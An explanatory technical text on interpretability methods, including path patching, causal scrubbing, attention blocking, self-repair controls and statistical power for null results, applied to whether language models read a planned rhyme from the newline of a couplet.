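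The total effect of the newline is how much the output changes when a researcher replaces the newline's whole state and lets everything after it run normally. Its direct effect on the last position is the change when the researcher patches only the read edges that run straight from the newline to that position. The indirect routes pass through other positions in the second line.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same under ordinary activation patching. In one, component A influences the output only through component B. In the other, A influences the output directly, and B also reads A and makes the signal stronger or weaker. Path patching can tell them apart because only the second arrangement has a direct route from A to the output.

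To test whether a route is enough to carry a change, a researcher inserts the donor's information through that route alone. To test whether the route is needed, the researcher replaces the whole state at the source but restores the recipient's information on the route. Gandikota and colleagues ran both tests. They first patched the heads that choose the panel, and the model switched to the donor's panel in 86% of cases. When they let only 16 later heads read the altered state in an otherwise unaltered run, the model switched in 89% of cases, so this route was enough to carry the change. It was also needed, because the original answer came back in 99.8% of cases when they kept the original patch but gave those 16 heads the unaltered values.

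A researcher could do the same with a couplet, first patching only the read edges from the newline. They would then patch the whole newline but keep the recipient's keys and values on all its read edges. Any effect that remains in this second test must come through the first word of the second line.

Removing information and inserting it often give different results. As with knockout, removing the rhyme from the newline may have no effect if the cue word also supplies it, even though the newline alone would be enough. If a head needs information from both, removing either one breaks the rhyme, but inserting only one doesn't restore it. With "fright" and "fear", a patch also removes one rhyme while inserting another, so it makes sense to measure both the fall in words that rhyme with "fright" and the rise in words that rhyme with "fear". If only the fall occurs, the patch may simply have damaged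 the model's ability to rhyme.

### The recovered fraction

To compare routes, researchers express the effect of a patch as a share of the difference between the donor run and the recipient run:

recovered fraction = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

The measure can be the share of lines that end in the donor's rhyme family, or a difference between two logits. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For example, if both runs contain the words "and hoped that dawn would end the", the researcher subtracts the logit of "night" from that of "year", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows invented results, with probabilities calculated over only these two words.

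| Intervention | Logit difference | Recovered fraction | Probability of "year" | Recovered fraction by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recipient run) | −3.0 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| One read edge | −2.5 | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| All read edges to the last position | −1.0 | 40% | 27% | 27% |
| Whole newline state | 0.0 | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| None (donor run) | 2.0 | 100% | 88% | 100% |

For the single read edge, the fraction is (−2.5 + 3.0) / (2.0 + 3.0) = 0.1. All read edges to the last position together recover 40% of the difference between the runs, or two thirds of what the whole newline recovers. Ma and Rui report their path patching results relative to the effect of the whole newline state, so their percentages can't be compared directly with fractions that use the donor run. The fraction can be negative or greater than 100%, and it becomes unreliable if the two runs hardly differ.

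The single edge recovers 10% by logits but only 3% by probability, since probabilities change little when one word is far ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust logit differences most but recommend checking each logit as well, because the difference also shifts towards "year" if the patch only makes "night" less likely. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing the metric or the way the altered prompt is constructed can change conclusions about which components are important.

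Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, add a reference answer that none of their hypotheses predicts. They subtract the change in its logit from the change in the logit of the answer of interest, which cancels any shift that affects all answers equally. For a couplet, the reference could be a word that fits the line but rhymes with neither "fright" nor "fear".

### Causal scrubbing

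A patch can show that a route is able to carry the rhyme while the rest of the model runs on its normal input. A stricter test replaces everything that supposedly doesn't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a systematic way to do this. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which components matter, how they are connected, and what information each one carries. In a single run, the researcher then replaces the states that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with states from random other inputs, and replaces each relevant state with one from another input that agrees with the original on the information in question. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

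One hypothesis is that the second line reads the rhyme sound from the newline and that nothing else in the first line matters for the rhyme. To test this, a researcher would take the newline's keys and values from another poem whose first line rhymes with "fright", and the keys and values for the rest of the first line from poems with any rhyme. The hypothesis would pass the test if the model still rhymed with "fright" as often as before. If the second line needed to read the cue word itself, the model would fail to rhyme with "fright".

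Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that tests which routes matter but not what information they carry. When they tested the standard explanation of how a two-layer model repeats earlier text, it accounted for only 28% of the effect. Adding more routes to the explanation raised the figure to 74%. Redwood Research tested a similar explanation with causal scrubbing and recovered 35% of the model's performance, or 86% after several revisions. One of the Redwood researchers later wrote that few researchers had adopted causal scrubbing, partly because it is laborious and makes their explanations look bad.

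More recently, Kale and colleagues used path patching to find out what a model carries forward when it answers "Where is the ball?" from the facts that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. Donor states that shared only the name "Alice" with the hypothesis multiplied the odds of the matching place by 3.2 to 3.4 in three models. Donor states that shared only the final answer, or only the fact's place in the list, lowered those odds. These results support the view that the state carries the name.

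Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two kinds of information that always occur together in the data. If a model planned "night" in every poem that rhymes with "fright", the test could not show whether the newline held the word or only its sound. Ma and Rui suggest that it may still help show whether a model normally reads the rhyme from the newline or responds to it only when a patch has put it there.

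## Which results would show reading and not recomputation?

A rhyme that persists under one intervention may have come from either the newline or the cue word, since a model may be able to use both. The table shows what each of the four accounts of a correct rhyme predicts for five interventions, which together narrow down the source. "Kept" means that the second line rhymes with the cue word about as often as without the intervention, and "lost" means that it rhymes only as often as by chance. The blocks on the second line cover all its positions, heads and layers.

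| Intervention | Stored choice | Stored sound | Return to the cue word | Late choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the read edges from the second line to the newline | Lost | Lost | Kept | Either |
| Block the second line from reading the cue word | Kept | Kept | Lost | Either |
| Block both | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Block the write edge from the cue word to the newline | Lost | Lost | Kept | Either |
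| Give the newline a donor's rhyme | Donor's rhyme | Donor's rhyme | Original rhyme | Either |

The last column has "either" because a model that chooses late can take the sound from the newline or from the cue word, and its results then match those for stored sound or for return to the cue word, respectively. Late choice differs from both in that no intervention should change the earlier words of the line in a way that prepares for a particular ending.

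If the second line still rhymes when attention to the newline is blocked, the rhyme must have another source, so neither stored account can be the full explanation. If the rhyme disappears but the line is otherwise well formed, that rules out a return to the cue word. When attention to the cue word is blocked instead, a surviving rhyme rules out the return account, and a lost rhyme rules out the stored accounts.

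Every account predicts that the model will lose the rhyme when a researcher blocks both sources, so that result rules out none of them. This condition checks that the masks work. If the model still rhymes, the information has taken a route that none of the accounts includes, for instance through "grab" when the researcher masked only "it".

Blocking the write edge leads to the same predictions as blocking the newline, but later tokens can still read the newline as an end-of-line marker, so a lost rhyme is easier to interpret. However, the sound may still reach the newline in two steps. Ma and Rui note that Gemma-3 treats the comma and the newline as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them. In Gemma-3 the comma can read the cue word and the newline can read the comma, so the mask must also block this path.

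In the last row, a switch to the donor's rhyme rules out the return account, and an unchanged rhyme rules out the stored accounts. All these conclusions assume that the model depends on a single source. A model that can use either source fits none of the columns, because it loses the rhyme only when both are gone.

### The two-by-two blocking design

To detect such a model, a researcher measures the rhyme rate with neither source blocked, with each one blocked and with both blocked. The rates in this table are invented:

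| | Second line can read the cue word | Second line cannot read the cue word |
|---|---|---|
| Second line can read the newline | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Second line cannot read the newline | 0.74 | 0.10 |

Blocking the newline alone costs 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06, and blocking the cue word alone costs 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Blocking both costs 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The part of the joint loss that the separate losses don't explain is:

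0.70 − (0.06 + 0.10) = 0.54

This part appears only when the researcher blocks both sources. Blocking the newline causes a drop of 0.06 when the cue word is readable and 0.60 when it is not, and the difference is again 0.54.

If the two effects had added up, the rhyme rate with both blocks would have been 0.64. Rates can't exceed one, so effects sometimes add up better when measured in odds (the chance of a rhyme divided by the chance of no rhyme). If each block had reduced the odds by the same factor with or without the other, the rate with both would have been about 0.62. Both figures are far above the observed 0.10, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap.

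The pattern shows that the two sources can substitute for each other. It also rules out a mixture in which the model depends on the newline in some poems and on the cue word in others, because the separate losses would then add up to the joint loss. If the model writes one fixed line per poem, and blocking never turns a failed rhyme into a successful one, then between 54% and 60% of the poems keep their rhyme as long as either source remains and lose it when both are blocked. The figure is a range because some poems may need both sources, and these count towards both separate losses.

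None of this shows which source the intact model uses. At least three models could produce the same four rates:

- One normally reads only the newline and turns to the cue word when the newline is unavailable.
- Another normally reads only the cue word and can fall back on the newline.
- A third always reads both and needs only one of them.

If blocking the cue word reduces performance slightly more than blocking the newline, that doesn't settle whether the model reads a stored plan or recomputes it. The drop from a single block depends on how well the model can use another source instead, and a model that always reads the newline when nothing is blocked may still do very well without it. The mask may even create the substitute route by shifting attention weight to the cue word. This ambiguity affects real results, since Maar and colleagues ran all four conditions on Gemma-3-27B and found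 that either source alone was largely enough.

### Making the two sources disagree

In the conflict design, the second line can read both sources, but they support different rhymes. For example, patching the newline from the "fear" line into the "fright" line leaves the cue word "fright" in place. The shares of second lines that rhyme with "fear", "fright" or neither then show which source has more influence when the two conflict. Because no edge is blocked, the model isn't forced to use a source it would otherwise ignore.

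A null result from patching a single layer is weak evidence, because the patch may come too early or too late. Suppose the write edges act in layer 30. If the researcher replaces the newline's state only at layer 10, heads at the newline will later bring in the sound of "fright" again. If the replacement is only at layer 50, heads at later positions may already have read the original newline between layers 30 and 50. Researchers therefore usually test every layer separately and also patch all layers at once.

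If half the lines follow one source and half follow the other, both sources may influence the model in every poem, or the model may follow the newline in some poems and the cue word in others. A researcher can tell these apart by sampling many lines for each pair of poems, as Ma and Rui did with 20 per pair, and looking at each pair separately.

It also makes sense to run the experiment in reverse, with a donor state at the cue word and the original state at the newline. The researcher has to hold the newline state fixed, or it will pick up the donor's sound from the cue word. If the model's rhyme matches the newline state in both versions, that is better evidence of reading than a single switch, which might only show that the model responds to any patch with a clear rhyme.

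The test only works on models that rhyme often enough for a switch to be detectable. Jacopin could use only one of his models, Gemma 2 2B, which rhymed in 20% to 42% of lines on the prompts the design requires. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines, and he calculated that it would need to rhyme in 15%.

If the second line keeps the original rhyme, the newline may still contribute when the two sources agree, as they do in every ordinary couplet. If the second line takes the donor's rhyme, it has used something from the newline, but this could be a particular word or only a sound.

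### A stored result or a stored ingredient

The first table has identical columns for stored choice and stored sound, so a newline that holds only a copy of the cue word's sound passes all five tests. The model then still has to find a rhyming word, perhaps not until the end of the line, whereas if the newline holds "rabbit", the model has already chosen the word. Calling both cases "reading" hides how much of the work the model repeats or leaves until later.

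Hanna and Ameisen found a clear example of a stored ingredient in Qwen3 models. When the first line ends in "stayed", the model represents the rhyme there with separate features for the vowel and the final "d". It then begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the approaching line ending become active and cause attention heads to attend back to the end of the first line. These heads bring the sound features into the second line, where they lead to the word "laid". Later positions therefore read the rhyme's sounds from the end of the first line, but the model selects the word itself late.

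In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promote a particular word before the model writes it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". This looks more like a stored result, but such features seem to prepare short phrases within the second line, so they are not evidence that the model stores a word at the newline.

One way to distinguish a stored planned word from a stored rhyme sound is to patch in the newline state from a donor line with the same rhyme but a different planned word. Suppose the recipient line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which leads to "rabbit", and the donor line is "He craved a smoke and had to grab it", which leads to "habit". Both lines end in the same words, so their newline states would match if they contained only the sound. If the patch makes "habit" more common and "rabbit" less common,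 the newline state contains more than the sound.

Patching the newline might make "habit" more likely because the newline stores the topic of smoking rather than the word itself. The researcher should check whether the patch also makes other words about smoking, such as "ash", more likely. If only "habit" becomes more likely, a stored word is the better explanation.

As a control, Jacopin patched in the newline's state from a donor poem whose line ended in a different word with the same rhyme. The recipient's rhyme appeared in 114 of 420 lines, compared with 136 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. The control shows that patching does not by itself disturb the rhyme. But he only checked whether the lines rhymed, so the experiment can't show whether the patch also transferred the donor's planned word.

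The words before the rhyme offer further evidence only if the comparison stays within one rhyme family. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B towards words in "-ight", the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering changed the middle of the line as well as its ending. But a model that represents only the sound "-ight" might also write about brightness, because "light" and "bright" are common words with that sound.

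Rhyming words that require different grammar avoid this problem. For example, "eye" takes "an" and "sky" takes "a". If a donor that leads to "eye" makes the model write "an" before the closing word more often than a donor that leads to "sky", the difference can't come from the rhyme sound. This result would also show that the stored information affects an earlier word, which is the condition for backward planning.

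Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if suppressing it changes the very next word, changes at least one word between that one and the planned word, and removes the planned word from the output. They decline to judge cases where the planned word already appears in the prompt, because the model may simply be attending to it there. They also exclude cases where suppression produces nonsense. The next-word requirement may be too strict for couplets, because a model could begin its line with "His" whether the planned word is "rabbit" or "habit".

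### The regeneration test

A second line that leads up to its rhyme should contain clues to the rhyme even without the rest of the poem. Maar and colleagues use this in their regeneration test:

1. Let the model write the second line of a couplet.
2. Delete the first line and the last word of the second line.
3. Let the model supply a new last word from what remains.
4. Count how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family.

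For example, after a first line about a house "built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test gives the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and checks whether its next word rhymes with "brick". This prompt omits the first line and its newline, so any clue to the rhyme must come from the words that remain.

Some rhymes occur by chance, because certain rhyme families contain many common words. Maar and colleagues estimate the chance rate from how often the regenerated words fall into the other rhyme families in their data. For each family, they generated 1,000 couplets from 20 first lines. All 23 models they tested restored the original rhyme more often than chance.

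The first line's topic is a possible confound. A first line about fright may lead to a second line about darkness, and a line about darkness may end in "night" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Maar and colleagues address this by also steering the model towards a different rhyme after the same first line. If the regenerated word then tends to follow the new rhyme, the steering must have changed the words before it.

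The regeneration test is evidence of backward planning but not of storage, since a model that keeps attending to the cue word can also write words that lead up to its rhyme. To check the newline's role, a researcher can have the model write the line with the newline blocked or replaced by a donor's, then regenerate the last word without intervention. If the block brings the regeneration rate down to chance, the earlier words depended on the newline. If the rate stays the same but the original line no longer rhymes, the model used the newline mainly at the end of the line.

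Hanna and Ameisen used a variant in which the first line stays in place. They steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme by changing the sound features at the end of the first line, then let the models write a second line. They removed the last word from this line and from the original second line, and had the models complete both while steering them towards the new rhyme. If the models had written the steered line to prepare for the new rhyme, they should have completed it with that rhyme more often than they did the original line, but they did so about equally often for both.

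Without steering, the models restored the original rhyme after nearly 100% of the original lines but only about 60% of the steered ones. This gap may be only weak evidence that the original lines had prepared for their rhymes, because Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, which raises the first figure. Overall, their results suggest that the models carry the sound forward and do little to prepare for a particular word.

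### Computed for later use, or merely useful later

Later tokens may also read information from a position that training never shaped to help them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why earlier positions hold useful information. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this also happens to help later.

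The difference lies in the training signal. A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token. Let *g*(*i*, *j*) be the adjustment that would reduce the loss at position *j* by changing the computation at position *i*. The contribution of position *i* to training is then:

*g*(*i*, *i*) + [*g*(*i*, *i* + 1) + *g*(*i*, *i* + 2) + …]

The terms in brackets reward position *i* for helping later positions. Wu and colleagues removed them in what they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training does not reward those positions for helping later ones. The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

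Preparing ahead is clearly useful in one artificial task. At each position the model receives a number, and it sometimes has to output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer model can compute each sine when the number arrives and add them up later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

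On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier states remained without pre-caching. The gap grew with size among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale.

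In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a position's two jobs, predicting the next token and preparing information for later ones, interfere with each other. They inserted an extra token after every ordinary token, used the extra token to make the prediction, and kept mainly the ordinary token's state for later use. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes, by 0.068 at the largest (1.7 billion parameters). A control with the same amount of extra computation but no separation of the two jobs lowered it by 0.048. Separation accounts for about 0.02 of the reduction, which suggests a real but modest conflict at this scale.

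Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no use. For instance, features for a rhyme sound may be useful just before the closing word and appear at the newline as a side effect. This could explain why a probe can find the rhyme at a newline even when later positions don't read it from there.

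Their other results are mixed. Small models that they trained on children's stories had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. But in Gemma 2 2B, the more a feature mattered for later predictions relative to the next one, the less it contributed to a linear prediction of tokens up to five places ahead. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The correlation comes from general text, though, where few sentences require a particular word at a fixed place, so it is weak evidence about verse.

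Attention knockout and path patching can't distinguish these origins, because they test how a trained model uses a state, not why it learned to compute it. If they show that later words read the rhyme from the newline, that finding holds even if the rhyme is there as a breadcrumb. Rofin and colleagues offer an approximate measure of the origin that does not require retraining. They remove a feature at one position and divide the total change in all later predictions by the change in the next prediction. At the newline of the carrot couplet, a high ratio for a "rabbit" feature would mean that the feature matters little for "His" and much for the words after it, as one would expect from pre-caching.

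## Why can blocking attention miss a plan that is being read?

A model that reads a plan at the newline can still rhyme after a researcher blocks attention to the newline, just like a model that never used it. Attention knockout removes only the edges the researcher chose, and a transformer has other ways to move information between positions or to make up for its loss.

### Detours through other positions

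In the carrot couplet, information from the newline can reach "starving" through "like". Suppose the newline holds the rhyme from layer 15 on, "like" reads it in layer 20, and "starving" reads "like" in layer 26. The table shows how different cuts affect this route.

| Blocked edges | Does the rhyme still reach "starving"? |
|---|---|
| "starving" to the newline, all layers | Yes, through "like" |
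| "like" to the newline, layers 24 to 30 | Yes, because "like" read the newline in layer 20 |
| "like" to the newline, layer 20 only | Not by this route, but "like" may also read the newline in another layer |
| "starving" to "like", all layers | Not by this route, but "starving" also loses everything else it gets from "like" |
| Every position in the second line to the newline, all layers | No |

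Five words lie between the newline and "starving". If each is a single token, the information can pass through any combination of them, which makes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 detours in addition to the direct edge. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls the set of all detours between two tokens their runway. It points out that the later token can attend to the tokens in between but can't separate what they took from the source from their other contents. Blocking attention from "starving" to "like" is therefore a poor test, because it also blocks the other information in "like". It is better to block the detours where they begin. All 32 routes start with an edge from the newline to one of six words ("His", "hunger", "was", "like", "a" or "starving"), so blocking these edges in every head and layer closes them all.

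The best measurements of how much a detour can hide come from Gandikota and colleagues, whose model reads letters from a strip of panels. At the word for the requested shape, the model works out which panel to read, and it answers a few tokens later, after a colon. When they blocked only the colon from attending to the shape word, the model kept its correct answer in 99.7% of cases. It kept 90.6% when they blocked only the tokens in between, and 25.3% when they blocked both. As a control, they blocked all these positions from attending to the token just before the shape word, and the model kept 99.9% of its correct answers. Someone who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on what the model computes at the shape word.

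Researchers knew of this problem before they applied these methods to rhyme. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) traced how a model matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. Blocking only the direct attention from the verb's position to the word carrying the number lowered performance by about 10%, which the study calls relatively modest. But blocking attention to that word from all tokens had a significant effect.

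*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how models assemble words split into several tokens, found that the relays ran in parallel. In longer words, each middle token contributed less by itself, but together they contributed more. Corrupting all the middle tokens at once lowered the success measure at the last token by up to 9% in three-token words and up to 21% in five-token words. Testing the words of a second line one at a time could similarly make each look unimportant.

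### Self-repair

Even when a block stops the information, other components may compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues discovered this in 2022, when they disabled the three heads that copy "Mary" in GPT-2 small and other heads took over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues found that disabling the three heads changed the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

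McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a similar response, which they called the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, where a later layer compensated for a disabled attention layer. In GPT-2 small, part of the compensation comes from heads that lower the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When less of the network promotes "Mary", these heads suppress it less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads.

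Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text. They examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the output changed by less than the head's direct contribution because the rest of the model made up for part of the loss, but not all of it.

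More recent work suggests that the size of the model matters. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, disabled the heads that retrieve the name in six Pythia models and compared the direct contribution they had removed with the loss at the output:

repair = removed contribution − loss at the output

After losing a contribution of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, so it ended up slightly better than before. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Gupta and colleagues also fixed the compensating heads' outputs at their values from the undamaged run. The table gives the results for three of the models in logits, where a negative loss is an improvement.

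| Model | Removed contribution | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the damage appeared only when the researchers held both groups of heads fixed. In the larger models, holding them fixed also disturbed later computation, which pushed the loss above the removed contribution. If the trend holds for other models, self-repair should hide less damage in Gemma-3-27B than in the 2-billion-parameter models that some rhyme studies use. But the Pythia models date from 2023, and retrieving a name already in the text is easier than finding a rhyme.

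Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict, and they varied the strength λ of the signal in these neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). The contribution of a component further on roughly followed a straight line:

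contribution = *a* + *γλ*

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope *γ* that differed reliably from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they already opposed the main neurons in the undamaged model. Suppose that the main neurons contribute 3*λ* and one such counterweight contributes 1 − 2*λ*. The total is 2 in a normal run (*λ* = 1) and 1 when the signal is gone (*λ* = 0), so removing a contribution of 3 lowers the total by only 1. This happens because the counterweight stops opposing the main neurons, not because another component switches on. On this account a gentler intervention has the same problem, because the compensation shrinks in proportion. Patching in a donor's state has it too. At *λ* = −1 the total is 0, so a swing of 6 in the main neurons moves the output by only 2.

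On either account, a researcher can control for compensation by holding the compensating components at their normal outputs. For a couplet, this means running the model on a fixed text without the block, storing the outputs of the heads suspected of compensating, and holding them at these values while blocking the read edges. To find such heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of disabling each head, once with the main heads intact and once with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This ranking identified the eight known backups far better than methods that examine only the undamaged model. Holding everything fixed would be a mistake, though. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that MLPs in later layers turn the rhyme information that attention heads bring in into specific words, so holding those MLPs fixed would suppress the effect the researcher is looking for.

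When information takes an indirect route around a block, the result can also look like self-repair. In the panel task, 32 heads at the colon normally read the letter from the image, yet 88.2% of answers survived when Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads from the image. They searched all 1,152 heads for substitutes at the colon and found none. The tokens before the colon had already read the letter, and only 2.6% of answers survived when the researchers blocked these tokens from the image as well.

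### Leakage through the words already written

If a researcher keeps the line that the model has already written and blocks attention to the newline only for the last word, the earlier words in that line can reveal the rhyme. The regeneration test of Maar and colleagues can measure how much they reveal. Suppose that a model ends its line in the right rhyme family 80% of the time, and still does so 55% of the time when it sees only the second line without its last word. Even if the model depends entirely on the newline and the block is perfect, the rate can't be expected to fall much below 55%. The largest drop to expect is therefore about 25 percentage points, and a 10-point drop is about 40% of that. A researcher who compares the result with the rate of chance rhymes would badly underestimate how much the model relies on the newline.

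Letting the model write the whole line with the block in place avoids most of the leak, since a model that depends on the newline can no longer write words that prepare for the rhyme. The first word can still leak the plan because it comes from the newline's own state, so the researcher can supply a neutral opening. Ma and Rui did this in their patching experiments, where the prompt already contains the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that" after both "fright" and "fear". These words are the same for both rhymes, so they can't reveal which one the newline holds. But a fixed opening also prevents the model from choosing a first word to suit its plan, so it makes sense to run the experiment both with and without one.

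Jacopin compared the two designs on small open models. He first used prompts that stop just before the rhyme, and steering at the newline had no effect on the closing word. Such prompts leave the model nothing to plan, so he repeated the experiment with prompts that stop at the newline and sampled 8,640 complete lines. The rhyme still didn't follow the steering, so leakage does not explain the null result in these models. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the word he injected at the newline became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, an effect that the fixed text had hidden.

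A model can also rebuild a lost state from the words it has written. When Gandikota and colleagues asked for several letters, their model had to keep track of the panels it had already covered. The position of each written letter stored which panel the letter came from, and the comma after it used that record to find the next panel. When the researchers blocked the letter's position from attending to the image, so that it could not store this record, the next answer still survived in 91.4% of cases, because the comma's position could still find the written letter in the image. Only 18.2% of answers survived when both positions were blocked from attending to the image.

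### Cuts that are too narrow

In the same task, the comma needs to attend to the letter just before it. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these edges in all 36 layers, the model gave the correct next letter in only 27.4% of cases and mostly repeated the last one. When they blocked only layers 0 to 24, 96.9% of answers stayed correct, and blocking only layers 20 to 35 gave the same figure. The model could read the letter in early or late layers, so blocking even 25 layers appeared to have almost no effect.

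A block can also start too late to have much effect. Starting at a chosen layer, the researchers hid the next correct panel from the text tokens and counted how often the model moved on to the following panel. It did so in 84.8% of cases when the block started at the first layer, 72.2% at layer 20, 37.4% at layer 21, and 2.8% at layer 25, by which point the model had already made its choice. In rhyming tests on Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that patching the cue word loses most of its effect around layer 30, where the effect shifts to the newline. A block on the write edges that began at layer 35 would therefore probably change nothing.

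Testing too few heads can also miss a plan that is being read. Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of single heads at the newline and saw no measurable effect from any of them. Replacing the three heads that attend most strongly to the cue word had almost no effect, but when they replaced five heads, 46% of lines took on the donor's rhyme. In the panel task, patching 16 heads at the word for the shape redirected most answers. Blocking attention to the image in those heads and two others still left 84.9% of answers correct, while blocking it in every head at that position left 40.4%. The heads that can redirect an answer may therefore not be all the heads that produce it.

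A safer test first blocks the edges of interest in all heads and layers, with a block on unrelated edges as a control, and narrows the block only after the wide one has had an effect.

### Reporting a null result

"Blocking the newline had no significant effect" says little unless the experiment could have detected an effect. Suppose that a researcher samples *n* independent lines with the block and *n* without it, and that the model rhymes at a rate *p*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% significance level, the drop must be at least about:

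smallest detectable drop = 2.8 × √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With a rhyme rate of 0.80 and 200 lines per condition, the smallest drop that a comparison can reliably detect is 0.11. It would usually miss a fall from 0.80 to 0.74, and would need about 700 lines per condition to detect one reliably.

Lines from the same poem are not independent, so many samples from a few poems are worth less than they seem. If there are *m* lines per poem and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the effective number of lines is:

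effective *n* = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Ma and Rui sampled 20 lines for each of five pairs of poems. If the correlation between lines from the same pair were 0.2, these 100 lines would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. Ma and Rui accounted for this in their single-layer patching tests by resampling whole pairs. When they patched the newline in Qwen3 models, the upper limits on the share of lines with the donor's rhyme reached 21%, so their design could have missed a modest effect. Testing the same poems with and without blocking attention helps, because differences in how easily the poems rhyme then largely cancel out.

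Jacopin reports a null result unusually carefully. He fixed his criteria for success in advance. After he replaced the newline's state at every layer in Gemma 2 2B, 11 of 1,260 lines took on the donor's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. He states that the design could detect a rate of 1.4%. A complete switch would produce roughly 20 times that rate, since the model rhymed in fewer than a third of its lines. His earlier steering experiment, with one prompt and 20 lines per condition, could not have distinguished an effect of almost 40% from none.

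The newline patch lacks a positive control, an intervention of the same kind that ought to work. Patching the cue word would have been the obvious choice. With the newline patch, 33 lines opened with the word that ended the donor's line, compared with 4 without it, which is some evidence that the patch took effect.

Ma and Rui patched the cue word as well as the newline, and the comparison shows which of their null results are informative. In Qwen3-32B, patching the newline at all layers gave the donor's rhyme in 1% of lines, while patching the cue word gave it in 76%. Patching can therefore change the rhyme in this model, which makes the null result at the newline informative. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the figures were 7% for the newline and 1% for the cue word. Neither patch had much effect, so the experiment can't show where that model gets its rhymes.

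Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) give an example of a positive control for attention knockout in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. They gave a model an image and a yes/no question, then blocked the answer position from attending to either the question or the image in all layers. When the question came before the image, blocking the question had no significant effect, but blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. When the question came last, blocking it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking the image did not lower it. So for each null result, the same mask on the same kind of content had an effect when the order was reversed. Blocking random text of the same length changed accuracy by less than a point. They note that they cut only the direct edge, and that the question can still reach the answer through the tokens in between.

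In a couplet, blocking attention to both the newline and the cue word should destroy the rhyme, but this could happen even if the newline mask were faulty. A more specific check is possible in a model like Gemma-3-27B, where patching a donor state into the newline changes the rhyme. The researcher applies this patch, supplies a neutral opening for the second line, and blocks all read edges from the newline. If the donor's rhyme still appears more often than chance, the mask has left a route open.

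A useful report of a null result might then read: "We blocked every position in the second line from attending to the newline, in all heads and layers. The rhyme rate fell from 80% to 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of −3 to 5 points for the drop. We could have detected a drop of 6 points. The same block removed the effect of patching in a donor state at the newline."

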